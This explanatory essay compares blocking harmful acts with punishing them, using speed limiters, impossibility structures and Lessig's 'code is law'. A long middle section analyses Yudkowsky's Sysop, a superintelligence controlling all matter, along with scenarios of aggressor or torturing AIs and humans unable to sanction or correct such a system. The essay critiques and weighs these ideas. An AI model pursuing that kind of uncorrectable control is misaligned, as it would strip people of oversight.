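# Making Harmful Acts Impossible or Punishing Them Afterwards: Two Ways to Enforce Rules

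## What separates blocking an act from punishing it

A society can enforce a rule by punishing people who break it, as when it imprisons thieves, or by making the rule impossible to break, as a locked safe does. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, counts pyramids, fences and safes as early examples of the second approach, regulation by design. The comparison has become more pressing now that manufacturers and governments can program cars, phones and web browsers to block particular acts. Lawyers and criminologists have written about when they should do so. Philosophers have imagined machines that stop every serious crime, to ask whether people who could no longer do wrong would have lost anything worth keeping.

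A *sanction* is a penalty for breaking a rule, which an authority threatens beforehand so that people will follow the rule. *Deterrence* is prevention by threat, which leaves the act possible but makes it unattractive because a penalty is likely. *Blocking* is enforcement that makes the forbidden act impossible, or practically impossible, whatever the person wants.

### Four ways to slow a car

Legal writers on this subject usually use road traffic as their example, which is convenient because fines, speed humps, cameras and speed limiters all exist. Suppose a town wants cars to stay under 25 miles per hour on the street past a school.

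The town can threaten a penalty by posting the speed limit, setting a fine and sending out an officer with a radar gun. A driver who wants to do 40 can still do 40, and whether she does depends on how large the fine is, how likely she thinks it is and how late she is running. Such threats can fail almost completely. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, cites counts on the New Jersey Turnpike in July 1993 in which between 0 and 5.8 percent of drivers kept to the limit.

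The town can also make speeding less attractive by building a speed hump. Anyone who takes it at 40 gets a jolt and perhaps a damaged suspension. This happens at once, without a police officer or court, and it happens to an ambulance as well as to a reckless driver. Criminologists call the general approach situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime so that it takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. In one of their examples, robberies on New York's buses fell after passengers began paying with tokens and drivers carried less cash.

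A camera that photographed every speeding car would make detection certain. Real cameras fall well short of that but still reduce speeding. Cheng reports that in British Columbia the share of drivers speeding near camera stations dropped from 66 percent to 40 percent. But a father driving an injured child to hospital could speed past even a perfect camera and pay the fine later.

The remaining method is to prevent speeding with a car that will not go faster than the posted limit. Such cars are on the road. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026) describes a demonstration in Arlington in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 miles per hour on one street and 45 on another.

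Only the limiter blocks the act, but it is easy to confuse with the hump because neither needs a police officer. Cheng's scheme groups them together. He calls a law "structure" when it works by changing the circumstances of an act instead of simply forbidding it. Type I structure makes offenders easier to catch, as cameras do. Type II makes the act itself "more difficult or troublesome", which covers both the hump and the limiter. Many measures make the act harder and the offender easier to catch. Cheng's example is the steel mailbox, which keeps out casual thieves and forces determined ones to use welding equipment in the street, where somebody will notice. He concedes that a critic could fairly call the two types ends of a continuum.

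*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) argues that blocking an act differs in kind from discouraging it. In Rich's account, ordinary crime control gives people reasons why they "shouldn't" do something, and works only if those reasons persuade them. Blocking makes the attempt fail without changing their reasoning, so that they "can't" do it. Some legal scholars have argued instead that the two lie on a continuum, and that blocking is just very strong discouragement. I think Rich's distinction is right, but it is hard to apply.

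Rich's own article presents West Germany's rule that every new car must have a steering-column lock as an early attempt to make crime impossible, but a few pages later it describes the same lock as a device that deters theft by making it harder.

A more workable test is whether a measure still prevents the act when the person is not deterred. A driver who doesn't notice a speed camera, or doesn't care about the fine, can still pass the school at 40. A driver who doesn't notice a speed hump can also cross it at 40, though she damages her car. A working speed limiter keeps a driver at 25 regardless of what she notices or cares about. By this test, a lock is only a deterrent to a thief with tools and time, but it blocks nearly everyone else, so the definition of blocking has to include making an act only practically impossible.

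### Rich's definition of an impossibility structure

Rich focuses on one kind of blocking, which he calls an *impossibility structure*, a government mandate that blocks a class of crimes for everyone.

Blocking an act counts as a way of enforcing rules only if the government is behind it. A householder who bars her windows is trying to make burglary impossible, but she is protecting only her own house. If the government requires bars on every window, far more houses will have them, and the measure becomes state action, open to constitutional challenge. The government may also act indirectly. In Rich's example, it could require a device that limits a car's top speed by statute, or it could withhold funds from carmakers that leave the device out.

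The measure must also aim to make the act practically impossible. A traffic camera that catches every driver who runs a red light fails this condition, because a driver can still cross the junction. The camera affects her only through what she expects to happen afterwards, so raising the chance of a fine to 100 percent gives excellent deterrence but does not block the act. People may say the camera makes running the light "impossible", but they mean that nobody can do it and get away with it. To block the offense, Rich suggests, a government would have to require a device in every car that senses the red light and applies the brakes.

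Finally, the measure must cover everyone, without any finding that a particular person is dangerous. Many American courts can order a convicted drunk driver to fit an ignition interlock, a lock that keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Rich classes that order as traditional crime control, whereas the same lock in every new car would be an impossibility structure. The hardware could be identical, and so could the experience of a driver who has been drinking, but the justification differs. The court restricts the convicted driver because of what it found after a hearing. Restricting ordinary buyers of new cars, without any such finding, needs another justification, such as the number of deaths the lock would prevent.

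Virginia's speed limiters block an act but don't meet every part of Rich's definition of an impossibility structure. According to the Virginia DMV's page *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, courts have been able since July 1, 2026 to order the device for drivers convicted of racing or certain kinds of reckless driving. Drivers with too many demerit points can choose between a 90-day suspension and nine months with a limiter. The government is behind the program, and the device makes speeding practically impossible, but it falls outside the definition because it reaches only people with a record. Software that a private company writes to refuse certain acts can also block them, but it fails the definition because no government mandates it.

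The Virginia device also shows how much a real block can depend on other measures. WTVR's *New Virginia law allows judges to require speed-limiting tech for some drivers* (2026) reports that the limiter allows a few seconds of extra speed for overtaking. Cheng had proposed a more generous exception for universal limiters, an emergency switch that would lift the limit and alert the police. Such a switch would be an *override*, a built-in way for a person to go ahead despite the block, usually leaving a record. WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting devices* (2025) explains that tampering with the Virginia limiter is a crime, with up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. The ban on tampering is a *supporting restriction*, a further limit that enforcement needs in order to work, and it makes the block on speeding depend on an ordinary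 threat of punishment.

### What a threat takes for granted

A threat can work only on a being that can understand it and act on it. Lucy, a legal philosopher, writes that law assumes the people it governs can understand rules, deliberate, and control their conduct in light of those rules. Deliberation connects the understanding to the conduct. He writes that he could command the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on October 14 every year, but the command would be silly because trees can neither understand it nor act on it.

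These assumptions also put demands on the rule-maker. If law is to guide people, its rules must be public, clear, general and fairly stable. They must not contradict one another, apply to past acts or require the impossible, and officials must enforce the rules as announced. Lucy takes this list from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and treats it as the core of the rule of law.

Deterrence also assumes that the person knows a penalty exists, keeps it in mind when acting, and judges that it outweighs the gain. Robinson and Darley (2004), in *Does Criminal Law Deter?*, argue that offenders often do not meet one or more of these conditions. Many do not know the rule. Others know it but cannot apply it to their decision because of drink, drugs or the situation they are in, and some decide the crime is worth it because offenders are so rarely punished. Cheng describes a survey by the same two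 researchers in which people's beliefs about various legal rules were much the same whatever the law in their own state was. Robinson and Darley accept that having a criminal justice system deters crime, and doubt only that adjusting its rules can deter much more.

Blocking needs none of this from the person it restrains. The limiter holds a car to 25 whether the driver has read the sign, cannot read, is drunk or thinks the limit is absurd. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the wider approach *technological management*, which means designing products or places, or automating processes, to exclude certain actions or the people who might perform them. A car with a limiter excludes the action of speeding, and a driverless car excludes the driver. Lucy argues that both make what drivers know and choose redundant, which leaves the designers as the only people whose understanding still matters.

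Blocking can therefore work without meeting the requirements on Fuller's list. A secret speed limit is useless as a threat, since drivers can't obey a rule they have no way of knowing. A limiter could enforce a secret limit, or one that changed every hour or differed from car to car. A government might still publish its limits out of respect for drivers, but the method would work without publication. Lucy accepts that law and technological management, as he describes them, are idealized opposites, and that a sensible regulator might move by stages from signs to humps to limiters. He still maintains that the two ends differ in kind. The Virginia tampering offense complicates this distinction because it is addressed to people who can read a statute and fear a jail term. A scheme built on blocking therefore still depends in part on people knowing the law and fearing punishment.

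### Blocking the act and altering the desire

The driver in the Arlington demonstration had the accelerator pressed to the floor. The limiter kept her car from going faster but did not change her wish to go faster. A drug that removed that wish would have led to the same speed in a very different way.

Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, draws this line with the help of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Its violent protagonist, Alex, undergoes an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he begins to form the intention to hurt someone, he becomes so sick that he cannot go through with it. The prison chaplain in the novel says that Alex has lost the power to choose. Pugh thinks the chaplain is mistaken: Alex still decides on violence, and what he has lost is freedom of action, the ability to carry the decision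 out. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that changes Alex's emotions so that he never decides on violence in the first place. That version takes away freedom of choice. (If the nausea were only unpleasant, and Alex could push through it, the original treatment would be neither of these. It would be an instant and unfailing penalty, much like the perfect camera.)

A block can leave bad motives untouched, so Pugh doubts that it would count as moral improvement on definitions that require better motives. A block also tends to work only on the object it is built into, whereas a changed desire affects how the person acts everywhere. Virginia can therefore require a speed limiter in every vehicle that an offender owns or co-owns, which makes sense only if the offender would still want to speed in a vehicle without one.

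Some cases are hard to place. Rich mentions "chemical castration", drugs that suppress the sexual urges of offenders, as an early sign that medicine might make traditional crimes impossible. But the drugs work by removing the motive, which doesn't fit well with his statement that impossibility structures merely frustrate a person's efforts. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, or has just decided, the machine makes that person change his mind or forget the idea, without his noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they stress that the machine removes the very ability to commit these crimes, whereas people can break laws at the risk of punishment. In that respect the machine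 blocks the act, but it does so by altering the decision, so the person no longer has the intention that Alex would still have while doubled up with nausea.

Even a measure that only blocks an act may eventually affect choice. Pugh cites Aristotle's remark that people choose among things they believe to be in their power. A driver who has lived with a speed limiter for years may stop thinking of speeding as an option, although nobody has changed her desires.

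### The two questions

Writers on blocking disagree about which method interferes more with what people do. Blocking can interfere more because a speed limiter stops a driver from speeding even when she has good reason to, while a fine leaves her able to. Persson and Savulescu grant that removing an ability might count as a greater interference than a law, and defend it only for the gravest crimes. But a credible threat of punishment needs patrols, traffic stops, trials and prisons, and Rich includes these burdens, some of which fall on innocent people, when he weighs harms and benefits. A fair comparison must weigh everything a block prevents, including harmless or justified acts (*over-blocking*), and every supporting restriction it needs, against everything punishment requires.

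The other question is what people lose when they can no longer choose to do wrong. Savulescu and Persson, quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), argue that the God Machine only makes impossible what people were not free to do, since the law already forbids serious crime. This holds if being free means having permission. Drivers have no permission to do 40 past the school either, but they are able to, and most of those who keep to 25 decide to do so themselves. Lucy argues that replacing law with technological management would reduce the amount of human agency in the world, because people would no longer make decisions like that one. The two questions can have different answers. A limiter in every car might interfere less with drivers' lives than the present system of traffic stops, fines and court dates, while still taking away a decision that used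 to be theirs.

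## The Sysop scenario: rules enforced by the computer that everyone runs on

A speed limiter blocks one act in one kind of machine, but in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagined blocking harmful acts throughout the solar system. His *Sysop*, short for "system operator", is a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that controls all the matter around people as an operating system controls a computer. In the glossary, he calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do almost anything people asked, but would refuse requests to kill a neighbor or take more than a fair share of the solar system.

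The Sysop scenario is Yudkowsky's guess at what a benevolent AI would decide to do once it had outgrown its programmers. It takes up about four pages of his near-book-length proposal for building such an AI, and it starts from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads, human minds that run on computers instead of brains. They live in "polises", computers perhaps a few meters across, each with its own operating system and possibly trillions of citizens. The computing that a mind runs on is its *substrate*, and whoever controls the substrate controls what the mind can perceive, whether it can leave and whether it can die.

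Yudkowsky complains that Egan never explains why this world is peaceful. Everyone in it is free, immortal and rich, but a single aggressor is enough to start a war. What an aggressor could achieve depends on whether weapons or shields are stronger once technology reaches its limits. Yudkowsky thinks either could be stronger, and he finds a serious problem in both cases.

### One aggressor among many

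Suppose weapons are stronger than defenses, as they were in the twentieth century, when no shield could withstand a direct hit from a nuclear bomb. Suppose also that each superintelligent AI founds its own polis and runs it on its own idea of what is good. Yudkowsky compares the result to turning over a deck of cards. Most of the AIs are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. But sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it takes over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence.

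He gives no numbers, but if each AI has a probability *p* of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the probability that none of *n* AIs is an aggressor is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1 percent risk for each, the chance of having no aggressor is about 37 percent among 100 AIs and 0.7 percent among 500. Making each AI ten times safer only delays this decline as the number of AIs grows. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the chance is 61 percent among 500 AIs but falls to 0.7 percent among 5,000.

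The formula assumes that each AI's risk is independent of the others', which may be wrong. AIs built by the same people to the same design would tend to share faults. If all 500 were copies of one design that had a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, there would be a 99 percent chance of no aggressors and a 1 percent chance of 500. The risk could also fall as builders learned from experience, whereas Yudkowsky's card analogy assumes that the chance of drawing the ace of spades stays the same. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved with each new AI, the chance that no aggressor ever appeared would be about 98 percent, however many AIs were built.

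An aggressor with a strong weapon would still have to defeat its neighbors' combined forces, and 99 well-meaning superintelligences could watch for newcomers and fight together. But the argument for a Sysop doesn't require attackers to be able to break every defense. In Yudkowsky's telling, polises with impregnable defenses may survive, and the victims are the people outside them. Some people would always be outside, including the biological humans who stay on Earth in Egan's novel.

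The threat of punishment might keep the peace even if shields fail, but only if it deters every aggressor. Without a reliable shield, nuclear states have relied on the threat of striking back with submarine missiles that a first strike would miss. Yudkowsky's section doesn't discuss this kind of deterrence. It could work on an aggressor that wanted to survive and could not destroy all its rivals at once. It would also have to work on one that was indifferent to its own destruction, and it fails completely if nobody is left to retaliate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also makes credible punishment central to relations between people and machines. In its model, a selfish superintelligence cooperates when humans can punish it for misbehaving, and the bleakest case is a powerful superintelligence with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

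### The sealed community

If shields can withstand any attack, nobody can conquer anybody else, and Yudkowsky considers this case even worse. The ruler of a polis could create trillions of conscious beings to torture, and no outsider could break in to stop it. Yudkowsky calls this a "hell polis". The ruler would control the computer the victims run on as well as the polis's defenses, so they could not rebel, escape or even die without permission.

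The threat of punishment would do little to deter the ruler of a sealed polis. Outsiders might never learn of the crime, and if they did, they could not arrest the ruler or seize anything the ruler owned. They could refuse to trade, but that would matter only if the polis needed something from them. An earthly tyrant has to worry about invasion, or about a trial after falling from power, but this ruler never has to leave the polis.

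If outsiders cannot enforce a rule on a polis once it is walled off, they have to build the rule in beforehand. Yudkowsky therefore expects a benevolent superintelligence to put one operating system under the whole solar system, and later under all of human space, so that no polis ever has its own substrate.

He considers two possible results of the contest between weapons and shields, but there is at least one more. Shields might be strong enough to stop any single attacker but too weak to stop a large alliance. An alliance could then protect its members and force its way into a hell polis, and this threat might deter rulers. In that case, something like ordinary law enforcement between polises could work, and the case for a Sysop would be much weaker. Polises might also agree to inspect one another before anyone sealed the walls. But the inspectors would need the power to stop a builder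 who refused them and some assurance that the rules inside would never change afterwards, and a system that provided both would be most of a Sysop.

### How the Sysop would refuse an act

Ordinary computers already work this way on a small scale. A program cannot directly read a file or switch on the camera. It has to send a request to the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission and then either carries out the request or returns an error. The program has no other way to reach the hardware, so it cannot bypass a refusal.

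Yudkowsky extends this to physical matter. In a footnote, he imagines that the Sysop could be invisible to someone who strongly dislikes interference. That person could do whatever they liked with any matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy and expects the reality to be stranger.

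The would-be attacker is not fined or imprisoned, and he could try again a minute later with the same result. The Sysop blocks the act whatever he knows, wants or fears. Virginia has to threaten drivers with jail to keep them from tampering with their speed limiters, but the Sysop needs no such threat because the inhabitants of its world could tamper with it only by sending it requests.

Communities could still have laws of their own. Yudkowsky suggests that each might run a virtual operating system, or "Sysop skin", on top of the shared one, although he doubts that the future will look so familiar. A community that wanted a world without weapons, even toy ones, could have a skin that refused requests the Sysop would have granted. But a skin could not permit what the Sysop forbids. If its founders wrote one that allowed them to create and abuse another person, the request would pass down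 to the Sysop, which would step in. Yudkowsky doesn't explain whether members could always leave a community whose skin they had come to hate, so it is unclear whether they would live under its rules by choice or as prisoners.

The Sysop would also need *supporting restrictions*. Yudkowsky suggests offering each of the six billion people then alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with an equal share of the solar system. Uploads can copy themselves so quickly that the population could reproduce itself into poverty within seconds. To prevent this, he proposes requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give it a minimum amount of computing power. A scheme that began with a rule against violence would then also limit having children, although he adds that computing power might be so plentiful that no limit is necessary.

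The system would also cover people who stayed on Earth and refused the new technology. Yudkowsky expects the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence there, to make sure that nobody starts a hell polis or builds an AI on a home computer to torment it. The Sysop would therefore have to know what home computers were computing, and it is hard to say whether any computer could recognize torture in another program.

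### Omnipotence without meddling

Yudkowsky's footnote ends by claiming that omnipotence does not imply meddling, which is plausible as a claim about what the Sysop would do. A system that can stop any act may still stop very few, and a person who never aimed a laser at a neighbor's house would never see the error message. Innocent people might notice the Sysop far less than they notice present-day police, who stop and search some of them.

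To refuse the laser at the right moment, however, the Sysop would have to follow what everyone is doing with their matter, including the people who are making telescopes. Its rules also depend on consent. A person may be uploaded if she asks, but not against her will, so the Sysop would have to know what people had agreed to as well as what was happening to them.

Damien Broderick, a novelist and writer on future technology, told a mailing list in 2001 that he found the idea of a Sysop offensive under any name, including alternatives he had suggested, such as "Custodian" and "Steward". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, replied that such names bring human politics into a case where it doesn't belong. He argued that humans have good reason to fear a powerful human mind, because human minds evolved to boss one another around. But a mind with no wish to interfere could be as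 solid a safeguard as a law of physics that made interference impossible. The Sysop would take no interest in anyone's sex life, so lovers would be as free from its interference as if they were beyond the reach of light from the solar system, and nobody else could bother them either.

In the same message he compared the Sysop with the "Unix Scenario" proposed by Gordon Worley, another member of the circle. Worley's version has the same kind of underlying control but no conscious mind behind it. Yudkowsky thought people would find it easier to accept, though he considered it less plausible. He also mentioned that the first friendly superintelligence might quietly alter the laws of physics. He asked what difference the mechanism makes, except to human psychology, if in each case you can't hurt people without their consent.

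Whether the Sysop is a mind or a mindless rule affects how it could fail. A mindless rule cannot turn against the people it protects, but it might leave a gap that a clever attacker could use, and it would be hard to write one that distinguishes surgery from assault. A mind could close the gap and recognize the surgery, but it could also be mistaken about either or come to want something else, so the people it protects would depend on its continued good intentions.

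### Fixed rules and fitted help

Yudkowsky returned to the subject of meddling in *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay on what makes a life worth living. It starts with the legal practice of following precedent, usually justified on the grounds that people can plan and sign contracts only if they know how courts will rule. Yudkowsky had taken the practice for blind respect for the past until he learned this reason. On this view, law exists to provide a predictable setting in which people can improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

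He then imagines a powerful AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, gives you $250 and leaves. By one way of counting, you made 99.975 percent of the money yourself. But if you had been the sort of person who would do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million, so you would have ended up with $1,000,000 either way.

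A different AI gives you $1,000,000 without looking at what you will earn. You go on to earn the same $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This gift is 4,000 times as large, yet Yudkowsky's essay entertains the view that it interferes less with your life. If *e* is what you earn, and *e* is below a million, the first AI leaves you with

*e* + (1,000,000 − *e*) = 1,000,000,

so *e* cancels out and your work has no effect on the total. The second leaves you with 1,000,000 + *e*, where every dollar you earn is an extra dollar.

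The essay also gives the obvious reply that once the first AI has handed over $250 and gone, you really would end up with $250 if you stopped working. The objection to its help therefore concerns how it chose the amount, since a stranger who happened to give you $250 would have done nothing wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that people may reasonably care about this, because someone trying to live her own life wants the results to be hers, even though someone looking for a cure for cancer doesn't mind who finds it. A reader suggested a simpler formulation, used in the equation above, based on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less.

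Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, "free of meddling gods beyond that". People learn how gravity works and build airplanes that fly, rather than praying to it for an exception. They could treat an "illegal operation" error the same way, as a fixed feature of the world to plan around. This gives the designers of a block a reason to keep its rules public and stable, although the block would work even if they didn't.

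The essay does not mention the Sysop, but its concerns apply more to the Sysop's help than to its refusals. The Sysop described in 2001 refused harmful requests and would do nearly anything else its inhabitants asked. By 2009 Yudkowsky was worried that strong enough help can cut the connection between what people choose and what happens to them, and that help people fully trust can take away their reason to make an effort.

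Readers doubted that the rules could be as simple as gravity. One commenter pointed out that the improvements people want, such as protection from cruelty, involve complicated human concepts that may need an intelligence to apply. The inhabitants would then be living under an alien mind, if a fairly friendly one. Another commenter answered that judges' minds are also very complicated, yet people can predict judges because their own minds work similarly. That answer helps the Sysop only if it judges cases as a person would, so it does not help much if the Sysop's great advantage is that its mind is nothing like ours.

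### Objections to a single enforcer

Yudkowsky lists several objections to his own scenario. Nobody can be trusted with so much power, and relying on a single system is unsafe. It may be morally unacceptable to build any single rule into everyone's world. The people who hate living under a Sysop might also suffer more in total than the victims in hell polises would have without one.

He replies to all these objections at once by treating them as factual claims. The Sysop, in his account, is only a means to an end, so if any of the objections is true, a benevolent superintelligence will notice and set up many independent civilizations instead. By the same standard, he would no longer have a reason to expect a Sysop if someone showed that the aggressor and the hell polis were not real dangers, or that a Sysop would not help. He told Broderick's mailing list that the scenario was "a *prediction*,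 not a *decision*", useful mainly for showing that the problem of war between superintelligences had at least one solution that people could understand.

This reply suits the objection that people would resent a Sysop better than the objection that it is wrong to impose one rule on everybody. How much people would resent a Sysop is a factual question, at least in principle, but more facts may not settle a moral question. Yudkowsky hints that the moral objection has its own problem, since a ban on universal rules is itself a universal rule. The reply also leaves the decision to an interested party, because the superintelligence that would become the Sysop weighs the evidence on whether there should be one. If its builders made a serious mistake, the mistake could affect that judgment too.

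Yudkowsky argues that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that an AI that did not evolve among rivals would not have this tendency unless somebody put it there. He says his view depends entirely on only humans being corruptible in this way. He also rejects the idea that a group of AIs would be more trustworthy than one. Human committees work because members can catch each other's self-serving errors, but he thinks one AI can do anything that two can. Even an incorruptible enforcer could enforce the wrong rules, and his own book warns that there is no upper limit to the harm that a failure in building such an AI could cause.

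The objection about eggs in one basket can be quantified with the same 1 percent risk as before. Suppose 100 AIs each control an equal share of the solar system, each has an independent 1 percent chance of being a torturer, and shields win. On average, one share will be a hell polis, and the chance that all 100 will be is practically zero. If a single Sysop with the same 1 percent chance controls the whole system, the average amount of matter under a torturer is the same, but the risk is now a 1 percent chance of losing everything, with nobody left outside to help. If weapons win, the comparison changes greatly, because the 100 separate AIs have a 63 percent chance of including an aggressor. The Sysop is worth the risk if attack is much stronger than defense, or if its builders can make one AI far safer than the average of many. Otherwise, it adds the risk of total loss without reducing the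 expected harm.

Humans would also be unable to punish a bad Sysop. They could not strike, withhold taxes or revolt, because each of these would be a request that the Sysop could refuse. It could block any sanction they might have used to make a superintelligence cooperate, just as it could block the attacker's laser.

Some of Yudkowsky's contemporaries preferred other arrangements. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), describes two main options for a world with very powerful AI. The "AI Big Brother" is a dictator that aims at stability, keeps the peace and makes sure that no human creates dangerous technology. The "AI Buddha" keeps improving itself and tries to increase happiness, growth and choice together. Goertzel leaned toward the Buddha but called for much more research on the risks of both. The Sysop falls somewhere between them, since it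 keeps the peace by force but would turn its subjects into superintelligences if they asked. It also gives individuals a firmer guarantee than the Buddha would. Goertzel treats choice as one value among others, so when two beings' wills conflict he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall, while the Sysop's rules would protect both.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was more concerned with how anyone would get to such a world. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to neglect the political process in making AI safe. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's work.) In a later workshop paper, Hibbard found it puzzling that the institute insisted AI must obey strict design constraints to avoid a disaster. He asked who would enforce those constraints if not governments,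 and whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world first. Yudkowsky's arguments compare a finished Sysop with a finished collection of polises, and include no role for the people who would live under either in deciding which one gets built.

### What Yudkowsky changed in 2004

Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a different starting point. The first superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act where those wishes agreed, and it could replace itself with something else if that was what humanity would want. He credited Egan's *Diaspora* with starting him thinking along these lines.

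Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that a benevolent AI would prevent the hell polis. This later plan still starts with one very powerful system, but its process might permit such a place. He considers the possibility that only 20 percent of people would care about fairness to strangers. The other 80 percent might then support a rule allowing anyone with computing power to do anything with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". No voter would lose by this rule, because its victims would not exist yet. He calls this outcome a real possibility.

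A reader, Christian Rovner, worried that the design did not rule out such outcomes. Yudkowsky thought the worry came from a belief that some rights are inalienable whatever the majority thinks. He answered that the machine could find such rights only in people's minds, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. He added that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's considered wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway, perhaps a permanent one. As a safeguard, he discussed a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system started and could only approve it or switch the system off.

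He had also become less sure that the Sysop's basic rule was right. He had once wanted to rule out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but now thought that a world without any such contact would lose much of human nature. Infants were his hardest case. A system that respected only individual wishes might carry out the present wishes of a six-month-old, who has no idea of growing up, and turn it into something that would never become a human adult. He preferred to begin with a collective decision because it could later hand power to individuals, whereas a system that began with absolute individual rights could never return to collective decisions. He still hoped for a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time, but he left that out of the initial design too.

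Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the new theory was clearer than the old one but still discounted politics before the machine arrives. The charge of dictatorship has also persisted. In *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger called Axio recalls hearing Yudkowsky present the Sysop to an audience of five at a conference in about 2001. They objected, in good humor, that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and Axio sees the same absolutism in the ban as in the Sysop.

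The two enforce rules in nearly opposite ways, though. The Sysop needs no threats, while a ban on building one would depend on governments that can detect and punish violations. In 2011 Goertzel expected an agreement to give up selected dangerous technologies to become increasingly hard to enforce as technology advanced. He doubted that anyone could enforce one without "some form of AI Nanny", a machine guardian much like a smaller Sysop.

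## Lessig's argument that software regulates as law does

The inhabitants of Yudkowsky's imagined solar system can do only what the computer beneath them allows. In the 1990s the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that internet users were already in a milder version of this position. Many people then believed that no government could control life online, since users were anonymous and might be anywhere. In *Code version 2.0*, a revision of his 1999 book, Lessig (2006) replied that the internet's design created this freedom and that designers could take it away. He used "code" to mean the software and hardware that make the internet what it is. The book made "code is law" a slogan, which defendants later invoked in court.

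Lessig (1998) illustrated this argument in *The Laws of Cyberspace* by comparing two university networks. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. The provost, a free-speech scholar, had chosen this design because he wanted the university to protect speech as strongly as the First Amendment does. At Harvard, only registered computers could connect, and the university could trace what each one did. Both networks ran on the same basic protocols, but they differed because of a decision about speech.

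In *Lex Informatica*, the law professor Joel Reidenberg (1998) had already argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on everyone who uses a network. Even users' own settings create local default rules. He wanted policymakers to recognize such rules and use them deliberately. Katyal (2022) calls his theory the backbone of Lessig's book. Kaminski (2023) also concludes from it that the people who make these rules often work outside legal institutions.

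### Four constraints on a smoker

Lessig lists four things that constrain what people do, and illustrates them with smoking. The first is *law*, which at the time barred shops from selling cigarettes to anyone under 18. *Social norms* lead a smoker to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, though not at a picnic. The *market* sets the price of a pack. *Architecture* is Lessig's word for how things are built, which online means code. For smoking, it includes the smell that makes some cigarettes unwelcome indoors and the nicotine that makes them hard to quit.

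A government can work through any of the four. To get more people to wear seatbelts, it could fine those who don't, pay for advertisements that shame them, or subsidize insurers who give belt-wearers a discount. It could also require cars that will not start until the driver buckles up. Only the last is *blocking*. But Lessig's "architecture" also includes speed bumps and smelly tobacco, which only make an act more unpleasant. Cohen (2023) calls the scheme a "simple, flat taxonomy", and the flatness matters here because what is true of architecture in general may not be true of a block.

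### The lock and the law against trespass

The constraints also differ in timing. In a passage that James Grimmelmann (2005) quotes in *Regulation by Software*, Lessig wrote that law and norms "let you play first". Lessig imagines a neighbor who leaves an air-conditioned house empty for the weekend. Anyone who breaks in risks prosecution for trespass and the neighborhood's contempt, but only after getting inside, while the lock on the door takes effect as they try to enter.

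Like a speed limiter, the lock works whether or not the person knows the rule, and it needs no police officer or court. In his 1997 essay *The Constitution of Code*, Lessig compared this with the laws of nature, since nobody decides against lifting an elephant for fear of punishment. He made an exception for hackers, but most users cannot get past a request for a password. A political decision written into code can therefore feel like a fact of nature to the people who live with it, even though programmers can rewrite a password system in an afternoon.

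One of Lessig's examples fits this account badly. To stop the theft of car radios, he suggests, a government could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically so that it worked in only one car. The second method is cheaper and far less cruel. But a thief can still smash the window and take the radio. The lock makes the theft pointless rather than impossible, so it deters only thieves who know about it.

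### The poisonous flowers

Early in the book, Lessig describes a quarrel in an online game whose players own land and build houses on it. Martha grows beautiful flowers that kill anyone who touches them. Her neighbor Dank has a dog, which eats a stray petal and dies. When Dank complains, Martha tells him to get a dog that dies without pain. Her answer is less absurd than it would be in real life, because players can decide whether their dogs suffer and can keep a copy to revive a dead one.

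Dank asks why the petals have to stay poisonous once they leave Martha's land. Martha sells the plants to people who like the danger, so making them harmless elsewhere would ruin her. Dank then proposes that the flowers be poisonous only in the possession of someone who has bought them. A stolen plant, or a petal blown over the fence, would become harmless. This would protect Dank's dogs and also Martha's profits, since stolen plants would be worthless.

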